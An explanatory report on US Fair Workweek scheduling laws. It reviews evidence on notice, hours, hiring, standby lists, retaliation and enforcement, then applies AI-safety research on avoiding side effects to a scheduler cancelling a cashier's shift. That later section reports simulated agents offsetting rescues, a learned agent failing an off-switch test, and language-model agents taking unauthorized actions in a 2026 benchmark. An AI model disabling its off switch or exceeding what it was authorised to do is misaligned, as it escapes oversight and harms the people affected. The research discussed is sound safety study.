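The five-law study provides the best overall estimate of the laws' effects on schedules because it has the largest sample and doesn't depend on events in one city. Out of every 100 covered workers, about 13 more get two weeks' notice and about 8 fewer work a clopening in a given month. Perhaps 7 fewer have a shift time changed, though that estimate is less certain. New York's results suggest that a law can have about twice as large an effect on notice and clopenings.

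The gain in well-being is much harder to estimate. Schneider and Harknett's review found only two studies that measured it, one in Seattle and one in Emeryville, and both collected their data before the pandemic. The evidence is strongest for better sleep, which was found in both cities by studies with different designs, and also in the randomized experiment at Gap. The size of the improvement is uncertain. The Seattle study estimates an 11-percentage-point rise in the share of workers who sleep well, while earlier comparisons between workers imply a rise of 2 or 3 points for the same change in schedules. The evidence for reduced hardship comes only from Seattle.

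*The Effect of the Philadelphia Fair Workweek Standard on Workers* (Daniels, Ananat and Gassman-Pines, 2022), a third study, presented at a conference, found no effect on schedules or well-being during the pandemic. The researchers sent daily questions to hourly service workers with young children in fall 2019 and again in fall 2020. The second round took place after Philadelphia's law began but before enforcement started in June 2021, so the study tested the law only without enforcement. Some of the Philadelphia answers that the five-law study counted as "after the law" also came from before enforcement, which may help explain the city's small gain in notice.

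The Philadelphia result fits the idea that workers feel better only when their schedules change. New York, where notice improved by 25 points, would be the strongest test, but none of these studies measured sleep or hardship there.

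## Did employers shift the cost elsewhere or evade the rules?

A scheduling law makes employers pay a premium for some late changes. Planning better may be the cheapest response, and it is the one lawmakers want. But an employer could instead move the disruption to parts of the schedule that carry no premium, give people fewer hours, hire workers who are less likely to object, record a change as the worker's idea, or not pay the premium it owes.

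### Did schedules become irregular in other ways?

Most of the laws make employers pay for late notice but not for irregular hours. A cashier could get every schedule 14 days ahead and still start at 6 a.m. one Tuesday and 2 p.m. the next. Caleb Kwon and Ananth Raman's *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, published in *Management Science*, tests for this irregularity in Los Angeles with scheduling records from seven retail chains. Their 2023 working paper also covered Chicago and Philadelphia. In the study's appendix, they call Los Angeles the cleaner setting because the Chicago and Philadelphia laws began during the pandemic, which also disrupted schedules.

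Advance notice of shifts in Los Angeles rose by 8.6%, or by about 1.3 days per shift in a second version of the estimate. The share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. This drop of about 15 points is close to the 18-point drop in the Shift Project's Los Angeles survey, although the survey counted workers and the records count shifts.

More than 34.8% of shifts may still have missed the legal deadline. The law counts 14 days back from the start of the work week, so if the week begins on Monday, a Sunday shift needs 20 days' notice. A manager who changed that shift 15 days ahead would be late, but the shift would not be included in the 34.8%. But some late changes were legal because workers asked for them.

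Start times and weekly hours became no steadier. In a comparison of similar workers inside and outside the city, the share of shifts starting more than an hour earlier or later than on the same weekday the week before fell by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.6 to a rise of 1.4. Employers therefore don't seem to have made start times more erratic in exchange for giving more notice. The published study did not measure whether people worked the same days each week.

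Los Angeles requires premium pay for clopenings, which are consecutive shifts with less than ten hours' rest between them. In the seven chains' records, the share of consecutive shifts that were clopenings fell by only 0.2 percentage points, with a range from a 0.8-point fall to a 0.4-point rise. The Shift Project's survey had found a 32-point fall in the share of workers with a clopening in the past month. If a worker has 16 pairs of consecutive shifts a month, even the largest fall in the range, 0.8 points per pair, would lower that monthly share by at most about 13 points. The seven chains may differ from the survey's employers, but their records make the 32-point figure hard to believe.

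All seven chains use the same AI scheduling tool, which typically drafts schedules three to four weeks ahead. None changed the tool's algorithm, forecasts or planning horizon because of the law, so the tool did not factor in the premiums or optimize to avoid them. Managers provided the extra notice. They edit the drafts and can keep editing schedules after publishing them.

The city's minimum wage also rose in July 2023, three months after the law took effect, which could distort the results. Kwon and Raman checked this against a larger increase in July 2022, before the law, and found no effect on notice. A more serious limit is that only 175 of the 21,000 stores in the data are in Los Angeles, and all belong to large chains with legal and personnel departments. A small franchise might respond differently.

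### Did employers cut hours?

If canceling a shift costs extra, a cautious manager may schedule fewer people to begin with. Yelowitz (2022), in *Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full-Time Work*, found evidence of this. The share of workers with part-time jobs rose by 9.2 percentage points under four of the early laws. Most of the increase, 6.3 points, came from people working part-time for economic reasons, such as slack business or a lack of full-time jobs. Part-time work because of school or childcare did not rise significantly.

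Yelowitz used data from March 2014 to March 2020 from the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. The sample had 6,912 workers in retail, hotels and food service. He compared people in Oregon and the San Francisco, New York and Seattle metropolitan areas with people elsewhere in California, Washington and New York State, before and after the laws took effect. He found no significant change when he ran the same comparison for other industries, so a general local slump is an unlikely explanation.

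The main weakness is that the survey records where people live and their broad industry, but not whether a scheduling law covers their job. The New York metropolitan area includes suburbs and part of New Jersey, where the city's law doesn't apply. Within the city, full-service restaurants are exempt and shops owe no premiums for late changes. Only about half the workers in these industries worked for large employers. If only half the people Yelowitz counted as covered were covered, and the laws affected nobody else, the laws would have had to push about 18 of every 100 covered workers into part-time jobs to produce the study's result.

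Narrowing the sample should therefore make the effect larger. When Yelowitz dropped people living on the edges of the metropolitan areas, the estimate rose to 10.3 points. When he kept only employees of firms with at least 500 staff, it fell to 7.6 points, though the part due to economic reasons rose to 7.3. He suggests that small firms may also have changed their hours because they compete with large ones for workers. These differences are small compared with the margins of error, so they neither support nor refute the main result.

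Those margins are probably too narrow as well. Yelowitz calculated them by treating each state as one independent unit, but his data come from about five states, and the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty with so few. His comparison group for later laws can also include places that already had a law in force, such as San Francisco, a problem that the stacked method in the five-law study avoids. Yelowitz thanks the Employment Policies Institute for its support. The institute had already published two reports he co-wrote on scheduling laws.

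Other researchers have found no significant change in hours or jobs, but they measured different things.

| Study | Data | Workers studied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelowitz | Household survey | Residents of affected areas, by broad industry | Part-time work up 9.2 points |
| Schneider and colleagues | Survey of workers at large chains | Workers under five laws | Weekly hours down 0.4, not significant |
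| Kwon and Raman | Scheduling records | Staff of seven chains in Los Angeles | Hours per worker up 1.1%, not significant |
| Ananat and colleagues | Daily surveys | Parents in Emeryville | No significant change in total hours |
| Pickens and Sojourner | Government job counts | New York fast food | No significant change in jobs |

Several of these results are compatible with Yelowitz's. A count of jobs can't show whether a full-time job became a part-time one. The five-law study measures hours, but not precisely enough to rule out such a shift. If 9.2 of every 100 workers went from 40 hours a week to 25, average weekly hours would fall by 1.4, and that study's range includes a fall of up to 1.8.

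The Los Angeles records are a stronger test. A 1.4-hour fall would be about 4% of a 32-hour week, which is outside Kwon and Raman's range of a 1.6% fall to a 3.8% rise. They also found no significant change in hiring, turnover or the share of work that part-timers do. These results make a large cut in hours at these chains unlikely, though they don't prove that Yelowitz was wrong about other places in earlier years.

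By contrast, an analysis from the Illinois Economic Policy Institute and a University of Illinois labor project found that involuntary part-time work shrank faster in Oregon than in other states, according to HR Dive. But the figure covers all of Oregon's workers, most of whom have jobs outside the industries the law regulates, so it is weak evidence about the law. Together, these results suggest that the laws did not cause a general move to part-time work as large as 9 points, though most of the studies could have missed a smaller one.

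### Did employers hire different people?

*The Labor Market Impacts of Fair Work Legislation* (Gruber, 2026) uses government data on employment and earnings to examine whether some workers gained and others lost under Oregon's law. According to Schneider and Harknett's review, the law had no detectable effect on total employment or hours. In some of Gruber's models, however, men's employment, hours and monthly earnings rose slightly at grocery and food-service businesses, while women's fell, especially among new hires.

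One proposed explanation is that managers see men as more reliable when late changes cost money. A manager might assume, for example, that a mother is more likely to need a shift moved. The other is that men may be more willing to put up with illegal late changes, which gives an employer who intends to ignore the rules a reason to prefer men.

Either explanation would mean that some women did not get a job or got fewer hours because of the law. That would be perverse, because women with young children were among the applicants in Mas and Pallais's experiment who would give up the most pay to avoid irregular schedules. But the finding depends on the choice of model, and the data include some salaried workers whom the law doesn't cover. It is a good reason to check hiring by sex under the other laws, but it isn't yet enough to conclude that the laws hurt women. Kwon and Raman found that men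 and women in Los Angeles gained about the same amount of notice, but that comparison can't show whether the stores changed whom they hired.

### Late changes that cost nothing

Most of the laws waive the premium when the worker chooses the change. An employer shouldn't have to pay extra because someone asked for Friday off, but the exemption also gives employers a reason to make changes they initiated count as the worker's choice.

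| Place | A late change that costs no premium |
|---|---|
| Oregon | Hours that a worker accepts through a voluntary standby list |
| Seattle | A shift that a worker takes after a group message, to cover an absent colleague |
| Chicago | A change with no loss of hours, if both sides agree in writing beforehand |
| Los Angeles | A shift that a worker volunteers for to cover an absent colleague |

New York's fast-food rules have fewer exceptions than the rules in the other two cities that Lambert and colleagues studied. Employers there owe the premium even when the worker agrees, as the frozen-yogurt shop example showed.

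Oregon's standby list can be used for more than covering absences, unlike the exemptions in Seattle and Los Angeles. The National Law Review explains that workers must join voluntarily and in writing, and that they can turn down hours or leave the list without retaliation. Separately, the Oregon Bureau of Labor and Industries tells workers that they can ask in writing for extra shifts after the schedule is out, and that the notice rule doesn't apply to the resulting changes.

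In the earlier on-call example, half pay for unused on-call workers raised the employer's average cost from $450 to $495. The employer can bring it back to $450 by scheduling four people and contacting two more from a standby list if the shift turns out to be busy. If those two keep the time free and always accept, they bear the same $80 cost as before the law.

Workers on a voluntary list don't have to keep the time free, and some won't, but interviews with workers and managers in Oregon suggest why many might. In *Assessing the Initial Impacts of the First Statewide Scheduling Law*, Petrucci, Loustaunau and colleagues (2020) found that employers had largely adopted the rules on rest and advance notice, and that workers could generally tell their employer when they were unavailable. Many still kept themselves as available as possible because they needed more hours. For these workers, being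 on a voluntary list may be hard to distinguish from being on call.

This makes the standby list a cheap, legal way to keep much of the old flexibility, but it doesn't show how many employers use it that way. The idea that the list weakened the law reached the Oregon Legislative Assembly in *House Bill 3502* (2023), which proposed to repeal the list.

Scheduling records are little help in answering this question because Kwon and Raman could see from them that a manager had changed a shift, but not whether the worker had asked for the change, agreed to it freely or felt unable to refuse. Part-time workers in Los Angeles gained about 4% less notice than full-time workers, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Stores may need part-timers to cover busy periods, or part-timers may accept more "voluntary" shifts at short notice because they need the money.

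### Who gets the notice and the money?

Lambert and colleagues surveyed 1,781 retail and food service workers in and around Seattle, New York and Chicago, of whom 1,156 had jobs covered by a scheduling law. Respondents marked their workplace on a map so the researchers could check whether it was inside the city. For most kinds of schedule change, the researchers asked what happened the last time, and they adjusted the questions to each city's rules.

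| What workers reported | Covered jobs | Nearby jobs without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that meets the local law | 54% | 42% |
| Extra pay for staying late | 59% | 41% |
| Extra pay for added or moved hours | 60% | 38% |
| Extra pay for shifts too close together | 63% | 50% |
| Some pay for a canceled shift | 72% | 70% |
| Some pay after being sent home early | 32% | 31% |
| Offer of extra hours to current staff before hiring | 56% | 52% |

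The first four differences are statistically significant and the last three are not, though the differences for notice and for closely spaced shifts weaken once the researchers adjust for workers' characteristics. The laws therefore seem to have made employers more likely to pay for extra or moved work, but no more likely to pay for work they take away. This is bad for workers because the premium for lost hours is supposed to protect their income.

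Even the 60% figure probably overstates compliance. Outside the cities, 38% of workers reported extra pay for added or moved hours, although no scheduling law required it. Some may have had employers who paid it voluntarily, and others may have counted overtime or their ordinary wage for the additional time. If workers in the cities made the same mistake in counting, fewer than 60% received the premium.

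The rules fail most clearly when employers send workers home early. About two-thirds of covered workers got nothing for the lost hours. In New York's fast-food restaurants, where the premium is $75, 38% of workers said they had received it, though only 42 people answered. Lambert and colleagues suggest that employers may not realize they owe the money when a worker is happy to leave. 63% of covered workers said their employer had recorded the early departure, so an investigator could compare those records with the payroll.

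In Seattle, 57% of covered workers got two weeks' notice, compared with 33% nearby. In Chicago and in New York fast food, about 31% did, almost the same as outside the city limits. The New York result seems to conflict with the five-law study, in which New York improved the most. But Lambert and colleagues had no data from before the laws, and their New York fast-food sample included just 44 people outside the city. The five-law study is therefore better evidence of how much the law changed notice. Lambert and colleagues' survey is still useful for showing how many covered workers don't get two weeks' notice.

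The notice that shops give workers can closely follow the legal minimum. New York City requires 72 hours' notice, and 91% of covered retail workers got it. Only 31% got two weeks, compared with 71% of retail workers in Seattle, where the law requires two weeks. The 72-hour rule may have changed little, though, because 88% of retail workers outside New York City also got that much notice.

### What happens to workers who refuse?

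The laws let workers turn down late changes, but managers can retaliate when they set the next month's schedule. Among covered workers in the same survey, 87% said a manager had asked them to work extra or different hours in the past three months. About half of those workers had refused at least once, compared with 44% in nearby jobs without a law.

Of the covered workers who refused, 85% reported at least one bad consequence, compared with 76% outside the cities. More than a third got fewer hours or worse shifts in later weeks, and more than a quarter got extra or harder tasks. The laws prohibit this kind of retaliation. Among workers in covered jobs, 88% thought agreeing would help them get the hours they wanted.

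These are workers' own accounts, and someone who has just refused a shift may blame an ordinary bad week on her manager. But even a mistaken fear of losing hours affects whether she agrees to a late change. Suppose she expects that refusing would lose her a six-hour shift the following week, worth $90 at $15 an hour. She then has a reason to accept a change that costs her $60 in childcare and missed plans. If her employer also records that she volunteered, the employer may avoid paying the premium, and she is left with the whole $60 cost.

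The survey shows that a legal right to refuse hasn't removed the pressure to say yes. Only 60% of covered workers said that a manager had told them about the right. The survey can't show that the laws increased retaliation, because the workers who refuse inside the cities may differ from those who refuse outside.

### Can breaking the law be cheaper?

An employer that cares only about cost will pay a premium if cheating is likely to cost more. Let $\pi$ be the premium, $F$ the fine, and $q$ the probability that the employer is caught and has to pay both. Paying on time is cheaper only when

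$$q>\frac{\pi}{\pi+F}.$$

In Los Angeles, a worker denied predictability pay can receive up to $500 for each violation, on top of the pay owed. An employer caught withholding a $45 premium could therefore owe $545, so withholding it saves money on average if the chance of getting caught is below 45/545, or about 8%. The city can add $50 for each day it finds the pay was withheld, which lowers that threshold.

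But according to Kwon and Raman, a worker in Los Angeles must first notify the employer in writing, and the employer then has 15 days to fix the violation before she can file a complaint. If paying the overdue $45 counts as a fix, an employer could wait for these notices and pay only the workers who send them. If one worker in five sends a notice, the employer pays an average of $9 per premium owed instead of $45. The fine would deter only an employer that ignores the notice too.

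Enforcement of US labor laws typically starts with a complaint, so it depends on workers knowing what they are owed. In the three-city survey, 65% of covered workers knew about the right to advance notice, but only half knew they were due money for canceled or shortened shifts. This knowledge is hard to measure, because 85% of workers in jobs not covered by a scheduling law also believed at least one of the rules protected them. Fewer than half of covered workers had seen the poster that employers must display, and those who had seen it knew more about their rights.

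New York's biggest cases also began with complaints, but the city expanded them from a few stores to whole chains. Chipotle agreed in 2022 to pay about $20 million to some 13,000 workers over violations of the scheduling and sick-leave laws. In December 2025 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection announced a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks, including $35.5 million for more than 15,000 workers. The department found that Starbucks had failed to give most of its staff regular schedules and had often cut their hours by more than the 15% the law allows.

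Both settlements paid most workers $50 for each week they had worked during the period in question. A worker who lost hours on the day of a shift once a week should have received $75 a week in premiums, so the settlement paid her less than the law required. It paid more than required to someone who was given one extra shift a week at short notice, for which the premium was $15. Because the flat weekly sum doesn't rise with the number of violations, an employer that expects to settle has little reason to stop at one violation a week. Employers that cheat can also face fines, legal fees and bad publicity, but these too depend on the city's decision to pursue the case.

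### Which forms of shifting are real?

The strongest evidence is for nonpayment. Two-thirds of covered workers sent home early received nothing, and confusion in the survey could not plausibly explain enough of these cases to mean that employers generally complied. Pressure to accept schedule changes is also common, but it is just as common where no law applies, so the laws have neither caused nor removed it.

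The evidence suggests that the Los Angeles chains did not cut hours sharply or make start times much more erratic, and that New York fast food did not have large job losses. The five-law study found no cuts in wages or benefits. Gruber's results neither confirm nor rule out a shift in hiring from women to men.

Relabeling is the hardest response to judge. Employers' records don't distinguish a shift that a manager pressed a worker to take from one the worker asked for, and they omit evenings that workers kept free for standby calls that never came. Measuring either would require asking workers whether they or their manager first proposed each change, and what they gave up to be available.

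## Could a scheduler avoid harming workers without a list of every harm?

Scheduling laws protect workers from the practices they name, such as late cancellations and clopenings. But an employer can use a standby list to keep people waiting for a call without breaking any of those rules. AI-safety researchers have looked for general methods that would make a system avoid side effects nobody listed. They tested the main methods, published between 2017 and 2022, on simulated agents in small grids and games, so we can only infer how they would work on a real roster.

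Suppose that at 1 p.m. on a Thursday, a store's software evaluates whether to cancel a cashier's six-hour shift that starts at 4 p.m. Canceling would save the store $90 in wages and lose it $20 in sales, for a net gain of $70. To work the shift, the cashier turned down an $80 shift at a café and booked a babysitter who charges $40 even if the booking is canceled. The software's objective includes the store's $90 and $20 but not the cashier's losses.

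### Penalizing lost possibilities

A simple rule would forbid irreversible changes, but an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward $r$ at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a$ is the agent's action, and $s'$ is a baseline state. The deviation $d$ measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how much weight that deviation gets. With a suitable $\beta$, the agent breaks eggs to make an omelette but walks around a vase when breaking it would save only a few steps.

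They call their measure of deviation relative reachability. With $N$ possible states, it is

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\big(0,\;R(s';y)-R(s;y)\big)$$

$R(s;y)$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $y$. The formula averages the losses over all possible states. If the agent could fully reach all ten states from the baseline but can now reach only seven, the deviation is 0.3.

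In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. An agent with no penalty took that route, while an agent with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer one. A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to its starting state made no difference, because both routes made that impossible.

For a scheduler, the result depends on what the "state" includes. If the state is just the roster, canceling the cashier's shift at 1 p.m. makes almost nothing unreachable, because the software can restore the shift with one more command. The roster does not include the café shift or the babysitter. A fuller description of the workers' lives would include them, but Krakovna and colleagues note that the exact calculation is already impractical for anything more complex than a small grid.

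### What is the baseline?

The choice of baseline can create new problems. In another of their tests, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because it could not return to that state once the customer ate the sushi.

A second possible baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In a test of this baseline, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end unless the agent rescues it, which earns a reward. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. They avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline.

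A scheduler has similar choices.

| Baseline | Effect of canceling Thursday's shift | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's schedule | No penalty if the cashier was off last Thursday | Penalizes changes that workers asked for |
| No schedule at all | Moves the roster closer to the baseline | Favors removing shifts the software has already posted |
| Published schedule | Counts as a change | Ignores harm already in the schedule |

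The published schedule is the best of these for judging a late cancellation. It corresponds to stepwise inaction, because if the software does nothing at 1 p.m., the shift goes ahead. Fair Workweek laws also use the published schedule and set a deadline for publishing it. Without a deadline, an employer could avoid the penalty by publishing the schedule an hour before work begins.

But doing nothing is sometimes harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Because the car would crash if the agent did nothing, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. An employer could create a similar default by setting the software to cancel shifts whenever sales fall below a threshold. If the scheduler then did nothing at 1 p.m., the cancellation would go through and the scheduler would incur no penalty at that point.

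### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else later. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their algorithm draws possible future goals at random, estimates how quickly the agent could reach each one from its current state, and adds a bonus:

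$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future goal $i$. $V_i^*(s)$ is 1 if the agent has already reached goal $i$ and is smaller the more steps it still needs. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and a small fraction before that.

With this bonus alone, the agent again took the customer's sushi, because some future goals involved the dish. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added an imaginary second agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent gets full credit if it can reach a goal at least as quickly as the imaginary one, and no extra credit for being quicker. When chance plays no part, this replaces $V_i^*(s)$ with the smaller of $V_i^*(s)$ and $V_i^*(s')$. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to interfere with events like the customer's meal.

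The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per episode. In the last two tests, the agent collected coins and could trap boxes along the way.

| Method | Sushi taken | Vase hit | Box trapped | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
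| Neural-network approximation, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly until the grid became too large for it. The approximation handled the larger grid but still trapped about one box in three.

This method also runs the baseline from the beginning of the task instead of from each step. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default under the stepwise baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door. In a baseline that runs from the beginning, the door never opens and the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. This baseline would also attribute the store's automatic cancellations to the software. But if the software had done nothing from the beginning, nobody would have a shift, which brings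 back the offsetting problem. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to later work.

The cashier's Thursday evening would also count for very little. The method gives every possible goal the same probability, and "this cashier works on Thursday" is one of a huge number of goals. A designer could give it more weight, but would first have to recognize that it matters, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

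### Preserving the software's own abilities

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an action that changes how well the agent could pursue other objectives. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the new reward as

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary objective $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

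The auxiliary objectives can be random. Damaging a machine in a factory interferes with many possible goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a random selection of them will tend to leave the machine alone. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid tests, five random objectives were enough. An agent with a perfect model of its surroundings got the best outcome in all five tests, which included not bumping into a person and not disabling its own off switch, but a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

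*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states where an agent can easily disturb fragile green patterns. An agent using the method with one auxiliary objective reduced side effects by 25% to 72% on four tasks compared with a standard agent, and earned less reward on only one of them.

Suppose the store's software has five auxiliary objectives, such as covering Saturday or keeping the bakery staffed, and could score 100 on each if it did nothing. Canceling the shift lowers one score to 98, because the cashier may be less willing to help out later. The penalty is $\lambda$ times $2/500$, or 0.4% of $\lambda$. It is this small because the store can still schedule her on Friday, so its abilities have hardly changed.

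The penalty would grow if the cashier seemed likely to quit, because the store would then struggle to fill shifts. The method therefore accounts for some of the employer's hidden losses, but not the cashier's $40 babysitter bill. It would also protect workers who can't afford to leave the least.

Turner and colleagues designed the method to keep mistakes correctable, and it might well do that here. If the store later decided that notice mattered, the software could start giving more notice the following week, but the cashier would still have lost Thursday's pay.

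### Treating the objective as evidence

Software could also doubt that its stated objective is complete. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the objective as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb E\!\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w,\tilde M\right]\right)$$

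The designer writes down weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, but her true weights are $w^*$. The vector $\phi(\xi)$ describes the features of a plan $\xi$, such as how much grass a robot crosses. Under the formula, she is more likely to choose weights that produce good results in that environment, judged by $w^*$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she does so. The agent then uses $\tilde w$ to infer what her true weights might be.

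In the researchers' test, a designer wrote an objective for a robot crossing dirt and grass, and the robot later encountered lava. An objective that ignored lava and one that severely penalized it would have produced the same behavior in training, so the robot treated both as possible and chose the route that did best under the worst plausible objective. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the objective literally, even when its sensors had no label for lava. The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted all terrain into familiar types.

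Suppose the store tested its software only on schedules posted weeks ahead. An objective that ignores late cancellations would have produced the same rosters as one that charges $100 for each. If the software gives the two objectives equal probability, canceling the cashier's shift gains $20 on average ($70 minus half of $100), so software that maximizes the average would cancel it. But canceling loses $30 if the $100 charge is correct, so software that guards against the worse case would leave the shift alone or refer the decision to the manager.

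Inverse reward design tries to recover what the designer wants, so it could correct an oversight. But if the store has seen the software cancel shifts on slow days and kept the objective anyway, the software should infer that the store probably accepts the cancellations. The method therefore doesn't protect workers from an employer that doesn't mind the harm.

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) question whether there is always a true objective to recover. In their example, a person confuses two switches, one leading to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one. Any objective that looks right to her leads the robot to the wrong switch. She still has an expectation about the outcome, so they propose inferring such expectations and asking her about them. A store manager who chose "minimize labor cost" might similarly expect that nobody will lose a shift on the day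 they were due to work. Asking the manager could reveal that expectation, but not what her cashiers expect.

### Whose options count?

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, base the extra reward on how well other people can do after the agent finishes. One version gives the agent this total at the end of its task:

$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

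$r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount for the future. Each $V$ describes what a state might be worth to someone else, and $P(V)$ is the probability the agent gives that description. The agent starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s'$. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two values, losses to others count against the agent but gains earn it nothing extra. The researchers call $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ "caring coefficients."

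They tested a simpler version, which also rewards helping, in a simulated shared kitchen. When the next cook had a peanut allergy, an agent that considered only its own future tasks cleaned up but left the kitchen unsafe for her. An agent that considered her abilities took one more step to disinfect it. In another test, a tall agent considering its own future tasks put the salt on a high shelf, while the considerate agent left it where a shorter cook could easily get it.

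The cashier's case shows how the method could count a lost second job and a childcare booking. The table shows what her finances would be on Thursday in three situations.

| Situation | Her balance |
|---|---|
| She works the published shift | $90 − $40 = $50 |
| The store cancels at 1 p.m. | −$40 |
| The store never scheduled her, so she works at the café | $80 − $40 = $40 |

The store's roster is the same in the last two situations because she isn't on it in either, but she is $80 worse off after the cancellation. A measure based on other people's options can therefore detect a harm that the roster doesn't show.

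The software may have no data on the café or the babysitter. Suppose it estimates that half the store's cashiers are in her position and the other half have neither a second job nor childcare to pay for. Compared with the published schedule, canceling costs either type $90. Compared with never having scheduled them, it costs the first type $80 and the second nothing, or $40 on average. If $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\gamma$ are all 1, the software keeps the shift under the first baseline, because $90 is more than the store's $70 gain, but cancels it under the second. These figures ignore the value of a free evening, which would make canceling look less harmful.

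Another version of the method counts the activities other people can still begin. Suppose the software could move the shift to Friday, when the cashier has no babysitter and could otherwise work at the café. It treats three activities as equally likely to matter to her: working at the café on Friday, using Thursday's childcare for paid work, and visiting her mother on Saturday. The move would rule out the first two, so her score would fall from 1 to 1/3.

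*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to symbolic planning, defining side effects by changes in other agents' ability to act.

The kitchen model assumes that other people act only after the agent has finished, but a store's workers go about their lives while the software keeps changing the roster. The 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) handles this by adding to the agent's own reward, at every step, a share of the reward that others are probably receiving. It still assumes that those others follow fixed habits, but real workers respond to cancellations by refusing shifts, looking for other work or quitting.

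The preprint also gives a formula that considers only the person who would end up worst off. If a cancellation costs one parent $80 and 19 colleagues nothing, the average loss is $4, which is easy to overlook. The formula would give much more weight to the parent's loss.

More concern for others isn't always better. In a simulated workshop, an agent with a small $\alpha_2$ returned a shared key, which took it little effort. With a larger $\alpha_2$, it also carried materials for the next agent, which took more effort than it saved. Similarly, a store that never sent anyone home early could spend more on idle hours than its workers gained from them.

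### Side effects in language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks for language-model agents that operate email, calendars and other software. It checks whether an agent does something unauthorized while completing a request. Across 11 models, agents committed violations in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others. Among models that completed similar numbers of tasks, violation rates differed by a factor of 4.7.

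This benchmark defines side effects by what the user authorized rather than by the options other people lose. An agent told to cut Thursday's labor costs would fail if it canceled the wrong person's shift, but it could pass after canceling our cashier's, because her employer had authorized that change.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) also takes up the idea of avoiding irreversible actions. It describes POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues that blocks an agent's actions when they are hard to reverse. Whether such a guard would stop the cancellation depends on whether it checks only the roster entry, which a manager can restore in seconds, or also the text telling the cashier not to come in, which can't be unsent.

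An agent could ask before acting, but it would have to recognize when to ask. In the paper's experiments, none of the trained models learned to ask which contact a user meant when a name was ambiguous.

### Asking the people affected

In *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* (2020), Uhde, Schlicker and colleagues asked healthcare workers what makes a schedule fair. They interviewed three nurses at a retirement home and then surveyed 51 other workers, about half in hospitals and most of the rest in homes for older people.

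When asked in the survey what fairness in scheduling meant, 49% of the workers mentioned only equal treatment, 22% only individual needs, and 22% both. Nobody mentioned rewarding people for past work. Each worker then read 18 short scenarios in which two colleagues wanted the same day off, and rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7.

| Reason for wanting the day off | Rating when this reason won | Rating when this reason lost |
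|---|---|---|
| Personal need, such as a doctor's appointment | 5.06 | 4.07 |
| Equal treatment, such as having had few weekends off | 4.57 | 4.68 |
| Past effort, such as covering for sick colleagues | 4.11 | 4.99 |

The workers favored equality in general, but in the scenarios they gave the highest ratings to decisions based on need. If a designer asked workers only what they favor in general, the software might spread cancellations evenly and still cancel on a parent who had just paid a babysitter. The scenarios were about days off rather than lost pay, so cashiers might judge a cancellation differently.

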